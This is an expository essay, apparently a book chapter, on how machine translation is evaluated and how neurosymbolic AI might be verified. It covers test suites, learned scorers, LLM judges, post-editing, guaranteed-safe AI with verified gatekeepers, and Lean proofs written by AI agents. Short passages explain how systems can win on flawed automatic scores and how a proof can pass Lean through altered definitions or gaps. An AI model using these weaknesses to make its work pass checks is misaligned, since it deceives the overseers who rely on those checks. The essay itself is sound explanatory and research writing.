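A test suite is a collection of sentences that each test one feature, with a way to mark the translations. For Mr Muschler's question, a linguist might write patterns that accept any output containing "stop", "quit" or "give up" and reject "hear" and "listen", then have a person check the rest. Avramidis and colleagues used such patterns in their large test, so people had to read only the outputs that no pattern settled. Developers can rerun a suite on every new version of a system, much as the Air Force reran its collections of Russian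 sentences.

In 2026, for the eighth year in a row, WMT invited researchers to contribute test suites, and for the first time it explicitly allowed them to use language models to write and mark the suites. Machine Translate's programme lists suites on legal terms in varieties of German, gender bias in translation from Turkish, and the language of Korean games. Another, by Vasileva, tests for refusals and hallucinations. Nobody would have thought to test METAL for refusals, but new kinds of system fail in new ways, so developers have to keep extending the suites.

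How much a perfect result proves depends on how the tester chose the sentences. If a system fails on a share *p* of all sentences, the chance that *n* random ones all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, this probability is about 5%. So if 300 random sentences all pass, the failure rate is probably below 1%. A service that translates a million sentences a day could still get thousands wrong. Test suites don't use random sentences, so their results describe only the features someone chose to test.

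A tester can also compare the translations of two related sentences, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. When Fadaee and Monz changed 43 passengers to 45, they could see that something was wrong without a correct translation, because only the number should have changed. But the test misses errors that appear in both translations, such as turning painting into a strike. The tester also has to know which other changes are legitimate. In Russian, for example, the noun after "two" has a different ending from the noun after "five".

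### Scores learned from human ratings

BLEU counts the words a translation shares with a reference translation, so it can give a good translation a score of zero. Newer scores are meant to compare meaning. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the main kinds.

COMET-22 is a neural network that converts the source text, the translation and a human reference translation into lists of numbers, and computes a score from them. Its developers trained it on ratings that people gave to translations in earlier WMT contests. COMETKiwi does the same without the reference, a task called quality estimation. Most users need this kind of method because they have no human translation to compare against.

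A developer can also ask a large language model to judge a translation. Typically the model lists the errors and rates each as minor or major, and then it or another program computes a score. In one common scheme for human annotators, a translation loses one point for each minor error and five for each major one. Lavie and colleagues illustrate the task with the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano* ("We don't speak Italian"). The translation "I don't speak Spanish!" is good English but might score 25%.

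A list of errors is more useful to an editor than a score alone, because the editor can check each error. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can produce the score, the list and suggested corrections in one step. But the list also comes from a model whose workings nobody can read, so the errors it names may not be the real basis for the score.

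*Hy-MT3* reproduces results from WMT26's comparison of automatic scorers. In the table, the "Texts" column shows how closely score differences between translations matched differences in human ratings. The "Systems" column shows how well each scorer agreed with people about which translation systems were better. A perfect scorer would get 1 in both.

| Scorer | Method | Needs a reference? | Texts | Systems |
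|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET-22 | Learned score | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Counts shared runs of letters | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Learned score | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The language model did best without seeing a reference. A year earlier, Lavie and colleagues had found that language models were the best judges for ranking systems, but were worse than chrF and similar simple scores at judging individual texts. Surprisingly, chrF, which has no knowledge of meaning, ranked systems better than COMET-22 in 2026. This is possibly because the references in WMT (2026) were machine translations, some of them corrected by people. Good systems may word things more like these references than like a human translator's independent work.

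### Fluent Russian instead of Kazakh

WMT asks some researchers, whom it calls Breakers, to write examples that automatic scorers will get wrong. In 2025, Breakers showed that scorers could give good marks to fluent text that had nothing to do with the source.

Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026), in *MetaDocEval*, deliberately damaged translations and checked whether eight scorers gave the damaged versions lower scores. In one example, they used the French feminine pronoun *elles* for Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schroeder. The sentence with the pronoun is correct French by itself, so a scorer can detect the error only by using the names earlier in the text. None of the eight reliably judged whether a whole document was coherent. Giving them more text often made the results worse, and the best compromise was about three sentences at a time. A human reference translation could even make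 such errors harder to detect.

Kanojia and colleagues found a cruder failure by accident. They needed substitutes for human references in 16 language pairs at WMT26, so they had seven models translate 3,277 documents in several ways. For each document, they kept the translation that two learned scorers together ranked highest. A language identification program then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms where the program mistook Indonesian for Malay, but most of the others were fluent Russian or Ukrainian in place of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Of the 198 translations chosen for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian.

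The scorers presumably compared meaning and fluency without checking for the requested language. More elaborate methods didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried choosing the translation most similar to its closest rivals, but 87 wrong-language documents remained because several models had made the same mistake. They also had GPT-5.5 correct the chosen translations. With the first instructions, it left 21 of the 154 in the wrong language. Stricter instructions fixed nearly all of them, but GPT-5.5 then rewrote more than 98% of the documents to repair fewer than 5%.

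A simple penalty worked better. If the identification program named the wrong language, the researchers used

adjusted score = score − 3 × confidence

where the confidence, from 0 to 1, is how sure the program was of the language it had named. The count fell to zero. The same program did the counting, though, so zero means only that it found nothing more to flag, and the penalty also counted against correct Indonesian.

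Kanojia and colleagues concluded that format checks are exact, language identification is nearly exact, and learned scores are useful only after more reliable checks have removed the obvious failures. They tested three learned scorers against human ratings from 2025, and each picked the better of two translations only 56–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But even a small advantage over guessing adds up over many documents. In the six language pairs where they could compare the two, the metric chrF ranked 30 systems about as well using their machine-made reference translations as it did using human ones.

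### Winning on the score

Shy-hunyuan-MT led WMT25's automatic ranking but did much worse with human judges. Kocmi and colleagues present this gap as evidence that automatic scores are biased. The system was still in the top group of the contest's category for smaller, open models in ten language pairs.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which the organizers published before the human results, warned that its ranking could favor systems that produce several translations and use an automatic score to choose among them. Developers can also build a score into training. One method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* trains a translation network to produce translations that a quality estimation model rates highly, using those ratings as a substitute for human preferences. Human judges also found that the translations improved,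 so aiming for a score can work, but the score rises faster than the quality.

A little statistics shows why. Suppose a score is the true quality of a translation plus an error, and the error is unrelated to the quality. Let *Q* be the standard deviation of quality among the candidates and *E* the standard deviation of the errors. If both follow a normal distribution, then on average

gain in quality = gain in score × Q² / (Q² + E²)

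With the invented values *Q* = 3 and *E* = 4, a candidate that scores 10 points above average is only 3.6 points better than average. If the candidates are all good, so that *Q* is just 1, it is only 0.6 points better. In both cases, the rest of the 10 points is error in the candidate's favor.

Averaging the scores of hundreds of sentences doesn't cancel out the scorer's random errors as it normally would, because the system has repeatedly picked candidates whose scores were too high. Training can make this worse by teaching the network whatever habits the scorer overrates. Developers of phrase-based systems had the same problem when they tuned the systems' weights to BLEU.

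The strongest systems are the most exposed to scoring errors because their candidate translations differ least in quality. When Kanojia and colleagues looked only at the best translation of each paragraph from WMT25, COMETKiwi's scores had a correlation of 0.07 with human ratings, compared with 0.50 for MetricX, another learned scorer.

It isn't clear how much of Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead came from this effect. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate every system, with fewer samples from the weaker ones, so that it would not drop a good system from the contest because of a misleading score.

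A scorer can also favor a system because of where the reference translations came from. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of Kanojia and colleagues' own references. When they scored systems against those references, GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score, but it came eighth with human judges.

### Which translations can skip human review?

A company with a million sentences to translate can't afford to have people check them all. WMT26 therefore added a task in which programs had to pick out error-free translations, so that these could be published without further human work.

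The programs still make mistakes. Suppose 700 of 1,000 translations are free of errors, and a program correctly classifies 80% of the good ones and 80% of the faulty ones. It passes 560 good translations and 60 faulty ones, so almost one in ten of the translations that nobody reviews contains an error. WMT's measure for this task treats the two kinds of mistake alike, but a hospital would much rather review a good translation than publish a faulty one.

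Even the meaning of "error-free" is uncertain. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) had GPT-5.4 score each translation and passed those above a threshold. While developing the system, they counted a translation as error-free if human annotators had given it at least 85 points out of 100 and marked no errors. If two annotators had marked the same translation, it was enough for one of them to find no errors. WMT was using a new method of human annotation that year, so they couldn't know the right threshold in advance and chose a design whose results changed little when the threshold moved.

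Kim and colleagues accepted a translation if their language model found no errors in it, which is safe only if the model finds most errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared two automatic error detectors, one based on GPT-4o, with highly skilled professional translators. The detectors found only 33–44% of the errors that the translators had marked. Newer models may do better.

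Unlike METEO's grammar, these programs can handle text on any subject, but whether a translation passes depends on another system's estimate.

### How much do human reviewers catch?

Human reviewers miss errors too. In the same study, annotators from the WMT contest marked only 21% of the errors the skilled translators found. A second group using WMT's method marked 52%. The skilled translators found 90% of the errors the WMT annotators marked, so the gap wasn't mainly due to different views of what counts as an error.

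*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) tested whether better machine translation makes errors harder to catch. In 2014, 43 students in Japan corrected Google's statistical translation of a 486-word English passage about Steve Jobs. In 2017, Yamada gave 28 students Google's new neural translation of the same passage.

| | Statistical, 2014 | Neural, 2017 |
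|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the machine's translation | 31 | 10 |
| Share of them that students corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Effort, if translating from scratch is 100 | 75 | 79 |

The students who edited the neural translation caught a smaller share of its errors but produced a better text, because there were far fewer errors to begin with. They also changed less of the text, yet reported about as much effort. Yamada suggested that neural errors resemble those of human translators and are therefore harder to notice.

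The comparison has a serious weakness because the two groups may have differed in ability or training. They studied three years apart, and not all at the same university, although Yamada describes them as similar. The neural version had only ten major errors, so one very difficult error could also lower the correction rate by up to ten percentage points. The errors that remain in a better system's output may be the hard ones, whatever the system's design. None of the students were professionals, and in both groups the best corrected at least 90% of the major errors while the worst corrected about 40%.

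Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, avoided the gap in time and included a rule-based system. They had 33 translation students correct English-Finnish output from rule-based, statistical and neural systems, and recorded every keystroke and pause. The students most often deleted words from the rule-based output and inserted words in the statistical output. In the neural output, they mostly changed word endings or replaced words.

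Editing effort differed much less. Students typed slightly more per word when correcting the neural output, but returned to the same passage less often. The rule-based system was more likely to get certain verb forms and ambiguous words right, as Lucy had been in the German tests. Its readable rules presumably didn't help the students, who saw only the text.

In a pilot study, five students edited machine translations. 38% of their edits were unnecessary and 9% were wrong, and the unnecessary edits were especially common in the rule-based output. About 3% of the words they left unchanged needed correction. Counting edits, as Bentivogli and colleagues did in 2016, therefore measures the editors' habits as well as the machine's errors.

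### Rules that require a person

ISO 18587, the 2017 international standard for correcting machine translation, requires the same skills as the standard for human translation, plus a basic understanding of the errors that machine translation commonly makes. Yamada thought this reasonable but hard to satisfy, because systems change too fast for anyone to reliably predict their common errors. Following the standard is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it mandatory.

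Some laws require a human reviewer. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. The rule requires hospitals and other health programs that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex or technical. US immigration regulations require translators to certify that the English version of a foreign-language document is complete and accurate, and that they are competent to translate it.

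Both rules concern the person who takes responsibility for the text. A hospital would need the same review whether it used METAL or GPT-5.5 for the first draft. The health rule requires a qualified translator but doesn't specify what share of errors the review must catch.

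## Why would a neurosymbolic design be easier to verify and align?

Translation companies mostly check a translation after the system has written it. Advocates of neurosymbolic AI want to do more of the checking beforehand, on the system itself. They argue that if part of an AI system consists of explicit rules, people can read the rules, prove things about them, predict errors, and change the rules to correct those errors.

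| Property | Claim | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectability | People can find out what a network has learned | Extract rules from the network, or question it in logic |
| Error predictability | People can know beforehand where a system will behave safely | Prove that it meets a specification under stated conditions |
| Correctability | People can change a system's behaviour by stating a rule | Retrain the network until it satisfies the rule |

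### Extracting rules from a network

Developers align large language models largely by training them to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) thinks this takes too much effort, because there are too many exceptions to fix one at a time. He proposes a cycle in which developers train a network for a while, extract a symbolic description of what it has learned, reason about the description, and train the corrected knowledge back into a more compact network. They then repeat the cycle with more data. He calls this "alignment via knowledge sharing", and he expects developers to reuse the extracted rules in other tasks.

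His example is the relation "greater than". A network might learn from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller. Suppose developers could extract this rule from it:

if X > Y and Y > Z, then X > Z

The rule applies to towers of any height and to numbers, including those that no training picture showed. Exact rules also prevent errors from accumulating, because a program that applies correct rules to correct facts makes no mistakes, however long the argument. If a network gets each step right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets a whole ten-step argument right only about 60% of the time.

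The extracted rules may be wrong, though. Researchers measure them by their fidelity, meaning how closely they match the network, so faithful rules from a mistaken network contain the same mistakes. d'Avila Garcez hopes that repeated cycles will bring the rules closer to the real world, but says there are "no guarantees".

He also calls extraction the main bottleneck and thinks it may be impossible for networks as big as large language models. He would rather extract knowledge from small parts of a network during training. His claim about inspectability therefore applies mostly to possible future systems and offers little help with reading the models people use today.

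### Asking a network about zebras

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) examined GoogLeNet, an existing network that recognises objects in photographs. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell 150 pictures of stripes from 150 other pictures using the activity of GoogLeNet's neurons. The probe gives any new picture a score for stripes from 0 to 1. They made similar probes for other concepts, including horse-like animals.

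A framework called Logic Tensor Networks combines these scores, using versions of "and", "not" and "if" that work on numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers could then ask how true a statement was of the network:

for all *x*: horse-like(*x*) and striped(*x*) → zebra(*x*)

Over 3,000 pictures, the answer was 0.98. GoogLeNet apparently treated any striped, horse-like animal as a zebra. It classified a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra.

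To correct this, they added a rule that a striped, horse-like animal is not a zebra unless it is black and white. The rule's score rose from 0.09 to 0.94 after five rounds of further training. The network now scored the quagga at only 0.08 as a zebra, but still recognised it as striped and horse-like.

Changing how a neural translation system treats a whole class of sentences means collecting examples and hoping that training generalises from them. With Wagner and d'Avila Garcez's method, the user could state the change in one line. But the method still works by retraining, which risks side effects, and they don't report whether the network's judgements of other animals changed. The Air Force would have wanted that kind of check before accepting a new version of SYSTRAN.

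The figure of 0.94 is also not a proof. According to a footnote in the paper, "for all" here covers only the available pictures, not every possible picture as in ordinary logic. McDermott's warning about labels applies too, because "striped" means whatever the probe learned from 300 pictures.

### A cart that must not hit people

Engineers can prove more about a system if they keep its rules outside the neural networks. Suppose a warehouse cart has a camera and two networks. The detector reports whether a person is ahead, and the planner proposes to drive or to stop. A short program stops the cart if the detector reports a person, and otherwise does what the planner proposes.

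| Detector reports a person | Planner proposes | Cart |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Drive | Stops |
| Yes | Stop | Stops |
| No | Drive | Drives |
| No | Stop | Stops |

The camera can produce a huge number of different images, but each leads to one of these four rows. The cart drives in only one row, where the detector reports nobody. This proves that the cart never drives while the detector reports a person. The proof requires no knowledge of how either network works, and it still holds if someone replaces the planner.

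The warehouse wants something slightly different:

| | Statement |
|---|---|
| Proved | If the detector reports a person, the cart stops |
| Wanted | If a person is ahead, the cart stops |
| Missing | If a person is ahead, the detector reports a person |

No one can prove the missing statement in the same way, because no one has an exact definition of an image with a person in it. The engineer who wanted to prove that a program joins *hörte* and *auf* correctly had the same problem. Engineers can test the detector and estimate how often it fails. If it misses one person in 1,000 and the cart meets 500 people a day, the detector will miss one person every two days on average, even if the program never breaks its rule. The planner might stop the cart anyway, but if it uses the same camera, it may well miss the same people.

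How developers train such a system can hide the problem. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which a network turns images or sounds into symbols and a fixed program computes the answer. Developers can train the network using only the program's final answers. If everyone in the warehouse wears an orange vest, the detector could learn to report orange vests and still get every training example right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Richards and colleagues found that shortcuts can make a system easier to attack without changing its accuracy, though the visible symbols give developers a chance to notice them.

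The cart's design is an old one in engineering. In the Simplex architecture, described in 2001, a simple verified controller takes over when a more capable but unverified one gets close to the limits of safe operation. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's version, for work such as aircraft simulation and tracking satellites. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine can reject them, and validated physics software makes the final decision. They distinguish this from "an instruction asking a model to be careful", which is roughly what a line in a prompt is.

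### DARPA's assured regions

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested IBM's statistical translation system against SYSTRAN in the 1990s. In June 2022 it invited proposals for a programme on neurosymbolic AI. DARPA (2022) reasoned that learned systems lack transparency and robustness, while engineers can verify symbolic systems but can't make them cope with real-world uncertainty. The agency hoped that closely combining the two would give the strengths of both.

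DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), defines a trustworthy system as one that withstands attacks and changes in its surroundings, comes with organised evidence about safety and risk, and behaves predictably with respect to a specification. The programme's test case was an autonomous system that surveys a crowded city for the military. A separate team would try to break the systems, for example by changing what moves through a scene, and the target was to keep the loss of performance below 5%.

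DARPA also asked researchers to map where predictions hold, separating "assured regions", where analysis shows that a system meets its specification, from regions of no assurance, where they could only estimate the risk. METEO's grammar set a similar boundary around weather forecasts. METEO could check whether a sentence fell inside it by looking up the words, but a vehicle has to use its sensors to check whether it is in an assured region. If that region excludes fog, the vehicle needs a component that recognises fog, which is probably another neural network.

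In one first-phase experiment, teams were to demonstrate safe manoeuvres "while assuming perfect perception". In the cart example, this means assuming the missing statement. This is a sensible way to divide the work, and later phases were to join the parts and end with live exercises. When DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) named the chosen teams, the programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, said the agency believed that combining neural learning with symbolic reasoning was "the key" to trust. The programme was set up to test that belief.

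### Six designs under one name

How much anyone can verify about a neurosymbolic system depends heavily on how its parts fit together. In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted these systems into six types. The last column of the table adds a rough judgement, not Kautz's, of what people can establish about each type.

| Type | Design | Example | What people can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
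| 1 | A network takes in symbols and produces symbols | Neural translation | Nothing beyond what they could for any network |
| 2 | A symbolic program calls a network for suggestions | AlphaGo | Every move is legal, though perhaps not good |
| 3 | A network turns raw data into symbols for a program to use | The warehouse cart | The program is right if the symbols are |
| 4 | A symbolic program produces training data for a network | Networks trained on Apertium's translations | The rules behind the data, but not what the network learned |
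| 5 | Developers turn rules into goals for training | The zebra experiment | How well the available examples satisfy the rules |
| 6 | A network can call on a symbolic reasoner | A language model that uses a logic program | The reasoner's steps, but not when or how the network uses it |

On this list, neural translation already counts as neurosymbolic because words are symbols. d'Avila Garcez disagrees, saying that symbolic input and output aren't enough. The definition matters because AlphaGo's success isn't evidence that anyone can verify a type 5 network.

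Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, use scales instead of types. RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, and the 17 authors include d'Avila Garcez. The scale for assurances has five steps:

1. People have to validate the network from outside, because its developers trained it without requirements.
2. Training encourages the network to satisfy the requirements, as in the zebra experiment.
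3. The system handles some requirements loosely and others strictly.
4. People verify particular properties or outputs after training.
5. The design itself ensures that the requirements hold.

Some systems also give zero probability to any output that would break a constraint. Developers can use this to guarantee that a language model's text follows a given grammar, much as constrained decoding forces a glossary term into a translation, but the guarantee covers only the form of the text.

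A system can also score high on assurances while its decisions remain unreadable. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a network to search for mathematical proofs and writes them in the language of Lean, a program that checks each step. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is correct, however the network found it. But as Chiatti and colleagues note, AlphaProof can't explain why it tried a particular intermediate result. Like the warehouse cart, AlphaProof shows that a system can be verifiable or inspectable without being both. Mathematics suits this design unusually well, because a formal statement completely specifies what its proof has to show.

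Chiatti and colleagues consider assurances the hardest of the four principles to achieve in commercial software that combines networks with ordinary code. A correct tool doesn't help a language model much if the model picks the wrong tool or misreads the result.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a related proposal, which puts the explicit parts around an AI system, regardless of how developers built the system itself. It calls for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

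The warehouse cart shows why the world model matters. Suppose the cart travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 1 metre before braking and

2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre

while braking. If the detector works perfectly and reports anyone within 3 metres, an engineer can prove that the cart will never hit a person who is standing still. But stopping takes 1.5 seconds, and in that time someone walking towards the cart at 1.5 metres per second covers another 2.25 metres. The two would need 4.25 metres between them, so they would collide while the cart was still moving. The proof contains no mistake. Its world model simply has no walking people in it.

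Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, without predicting what each person will do. For the cart, the model could allow anyone to walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the verifier would have to cover every case. The detector would then need a range of at least 4.25 metres. The model would still not cover someone who runs, or a wet floor that lengthens the braking distance.

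They discuss the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately, and give three replies. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in 1,000. The formula is useful, but estimating ε takes experience of the real world.

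Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This shows at most that a machine could have such a model, not that people could read or check it. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to give up accuracy to be readable.

They can still reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least written down. That seems right, and it is probably the best argument for the approach. An inspector who reads "people stand still" in the cart's model can object before anyone gets hurt.

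The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding this approach through a programme that Dalrymple originally directed. One aim was to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that it had changed its plans for the programme. Dalrymple had concluded that ordinary AI models would soon gain many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop, so ARIA cancelled the funding competition for that work.

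In May 2026, the new director, Ammann, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and it will start with cybersecurity. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Software is a promising place to begin because an earlier DARPA programme built verified components that withstood determined attacks, including on a helicopter that could carry a crew. Writing such proofs by hand takes too much work for large systems, but Ammann expects AI to greatly reduce that work.

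As machines take over the proofs, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people will have to check those most carefully.

### How much does the rule control?

The cart's rule can only make it stop. The planner still chooses the route and speed, and an engineer who has verified the rule still doesn't know whether those choices are good. In a general-purpose assistant, the learned part does almost everything, so a few verified rules might cover very little of its behaviour.

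Grosvenor and colleagues would reply that rules need to cover only the actions that could do serious harm. This works well when a program can recognise those actions exactly, as it can with a command to drive, but less well for a chatbot, because the harm in a piece of advice depends on its meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications written in logic to use networks that recognise human concepts, but a rule against harmful advice would then depend on a network to detect harm, which leaves the same gap as in the cart's proof.

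Others doubt that the explicit part is worth adding. Sutton told *Nature* that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". His remark appears in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a reprint of a November 2025 *Nature* article. As in *The Bitter Lesson*, his objection is about performance, not verification.

### Does the rule say what people want?

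Verification can show that a system follows a rule, but even a complete proof can't show that the rule is a good one. A cart would still obey its rule if it never moved, or if it stopped for a passer-by and blocked a fire exit.

A rule can also change meaning when it is put into a network. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez describe a fairness rule for decisions such as lending, which says that any two people with the same risk should get the same result. But when the training method averages over people, it only pushes the two groups being compared towards equal results on average, so some individuals could still get worse treatment than others with the same risk. The researchers say that fairness and explanations are not enough to guarantee that a system has the right values, and they leave issues such as privacy and the avoidance of harm to future work.

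Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide. The highest-ranked one encodes everything people might want in every situation, and nobody knows how to write it. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

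Their answer is to start with narrower requirements. Engineers already write exact specifications for avoiding collisions or keeping a machine within safe limits, and they can often replace a vague idea such as harm with something easier to define, like a limit on how dangerous a newly designed molecule may be. This plan is reasonable for machines with a definite job, but like the partial specifications people use for translation, it covers only what somebody thought to write down.

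Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write down common sense more broadly, now has more than 25 million statements, such as that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile. From those two statements, a program can deduce that seeing your child would make you smile. In the article that Scientific American reprinted, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". Such rules have many exceptions. Some people don't love their children, and a parent at a child's hospital bedside may not smile.

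## What have today's neurosymbolic systems shown?

Neurosymbolic systems have had their clearest successes in mathematics. Mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove, whereas nobody has managed to write down common sense. In 2026 AI agents wrote two very large proofs, and a program checked every step. When developers apply similar methods to company policies or camera images, the program still reasons correctly, but a learned component has to supply the symbols it reasons about, and that component can get them wrong.

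### How a proof checker works

Lean, the program that checks AlphaProof's proofs, dates from 2013. Mathematicians rewrite a proof as code, and Lean verifies it, which saves them from checking it by hand again and again, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final decision. It accepts a step only if the step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results by fixed logical rules. Here is a simplified proof that the sum of two even numbers *a* and *b* is even:

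| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. *a* = 2*k* | *a* is even |
| 2. *b* = 2*m* | *b* is even |
| 3. *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4. 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*) | Distributive law |
| 5. *a* + *b* is even | Steps 3 and 4, definition of "even" |

If a language model writes 2*k* + 2*m* = 2*km* in step 4, no rule gives that result, and the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel checks only whether a step follows, so nobody has to understand how the model found the step.

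Somebody still has to read what the model proved. Suppose it defines "even" so that every whole number counts as even. The proof becomes very short and Lean accepts it, but the theorem is no longer about even numbers in the usual sense. Lean also lets authors leave gaps, marked with the word "sorry", and add their own axioms. A reader therefore needs to check the statement, the definitions it depends on, and whether the proof has gaps or extra axioms.

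### Fermat and the finite simple groups

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took him about a year to fix. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote a complete version of the proof in Lean in August 2026.

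The second proof concerns finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Every finite group breaks down into "simple" groups, and a theorem classifies all the finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean version of the proof in October.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Human proof | 129 pages, plus the earlier work it relies on | About 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles |
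| Time the AI agents took | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million |

In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, agents wrote a proof so long that reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take five months. People wrote only one line of Lean for the project, the statement to be proved. One program confirmed that the agents had proved exactly that statement, using only Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers in a different language, also accepted every part of the proof.

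A second kernel is useful because the first could have a bug. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, which could have let it accept a false proof.

The agents made mistakes. One approved an intermediate statement that assumed that if *r* times *F* equals *r* times *G*, then *F* equals *G*. This is true for ordinary numbers when *r* is not zero, but not for the objects in the proof. It also fails on a clock face, where twice 3 and twice 9 both come to 6 o'clock. Another agent objected, and the first one found its error. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time on a statement they could never prove, but the error could not have made the final theorem false. An error in the one-line goal would have been more serious, because Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

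Reading the goal takes more work for the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem is that every such group belongs to one of a few families or is one of 26 exceptions, so a reader also has to check that the Lean code defines those families and exceptions correctly.

The classification project exposed errors in the human proof, most of them minor. The most notable was in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but the published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their proof uses a different approach.

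### Checked but not readable

These proofs are verified, but people can't easily learn from them. In its own assessment, which Anthropic published, Claude described the Fermat proof as "not readable as mathematics". About two in five theorem statements in the proof's files repeat one from another file word for word. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

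The proof is also fragile. When the project moved to a newer version of Lean and its library, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files (19%) needed individual repair. Lean rejects broken proofs, so the maintainers can't miss a regression, whereas SYSTRAN's developers had to look for such breakage by comparing translations.

Formalisation has progressed quickly. Scientific American reported that a system from Math, Inc. had turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean. The company could not yet formalise proofs in many areas of mathematics because Lean lacked the basic definitions and results. For the Fermat proof, Claude's agents wrote many of the missing pieces themselves, and their proof is about 100 times as long as the sphere-packing one.

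"Checked in Lean" is weaker evidence when nobody has done the checks that Anthropic describes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Because of a sign error, OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code. According to Xena, AI-written Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it, and nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

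### Translating a policy into logic

The goal for Fermat's theorem is one line long, so people could write it themselves. A company's refund policy may run to many pages, so developers have language models translate it into logic. This is autoformalization, machine translation from ordinary language into a formal one. As with any translation, the result can be grammatical but have the wrong meaning.

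*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a chatbot's answers against a written policy. Amazon now sells it as a service called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives more detail.

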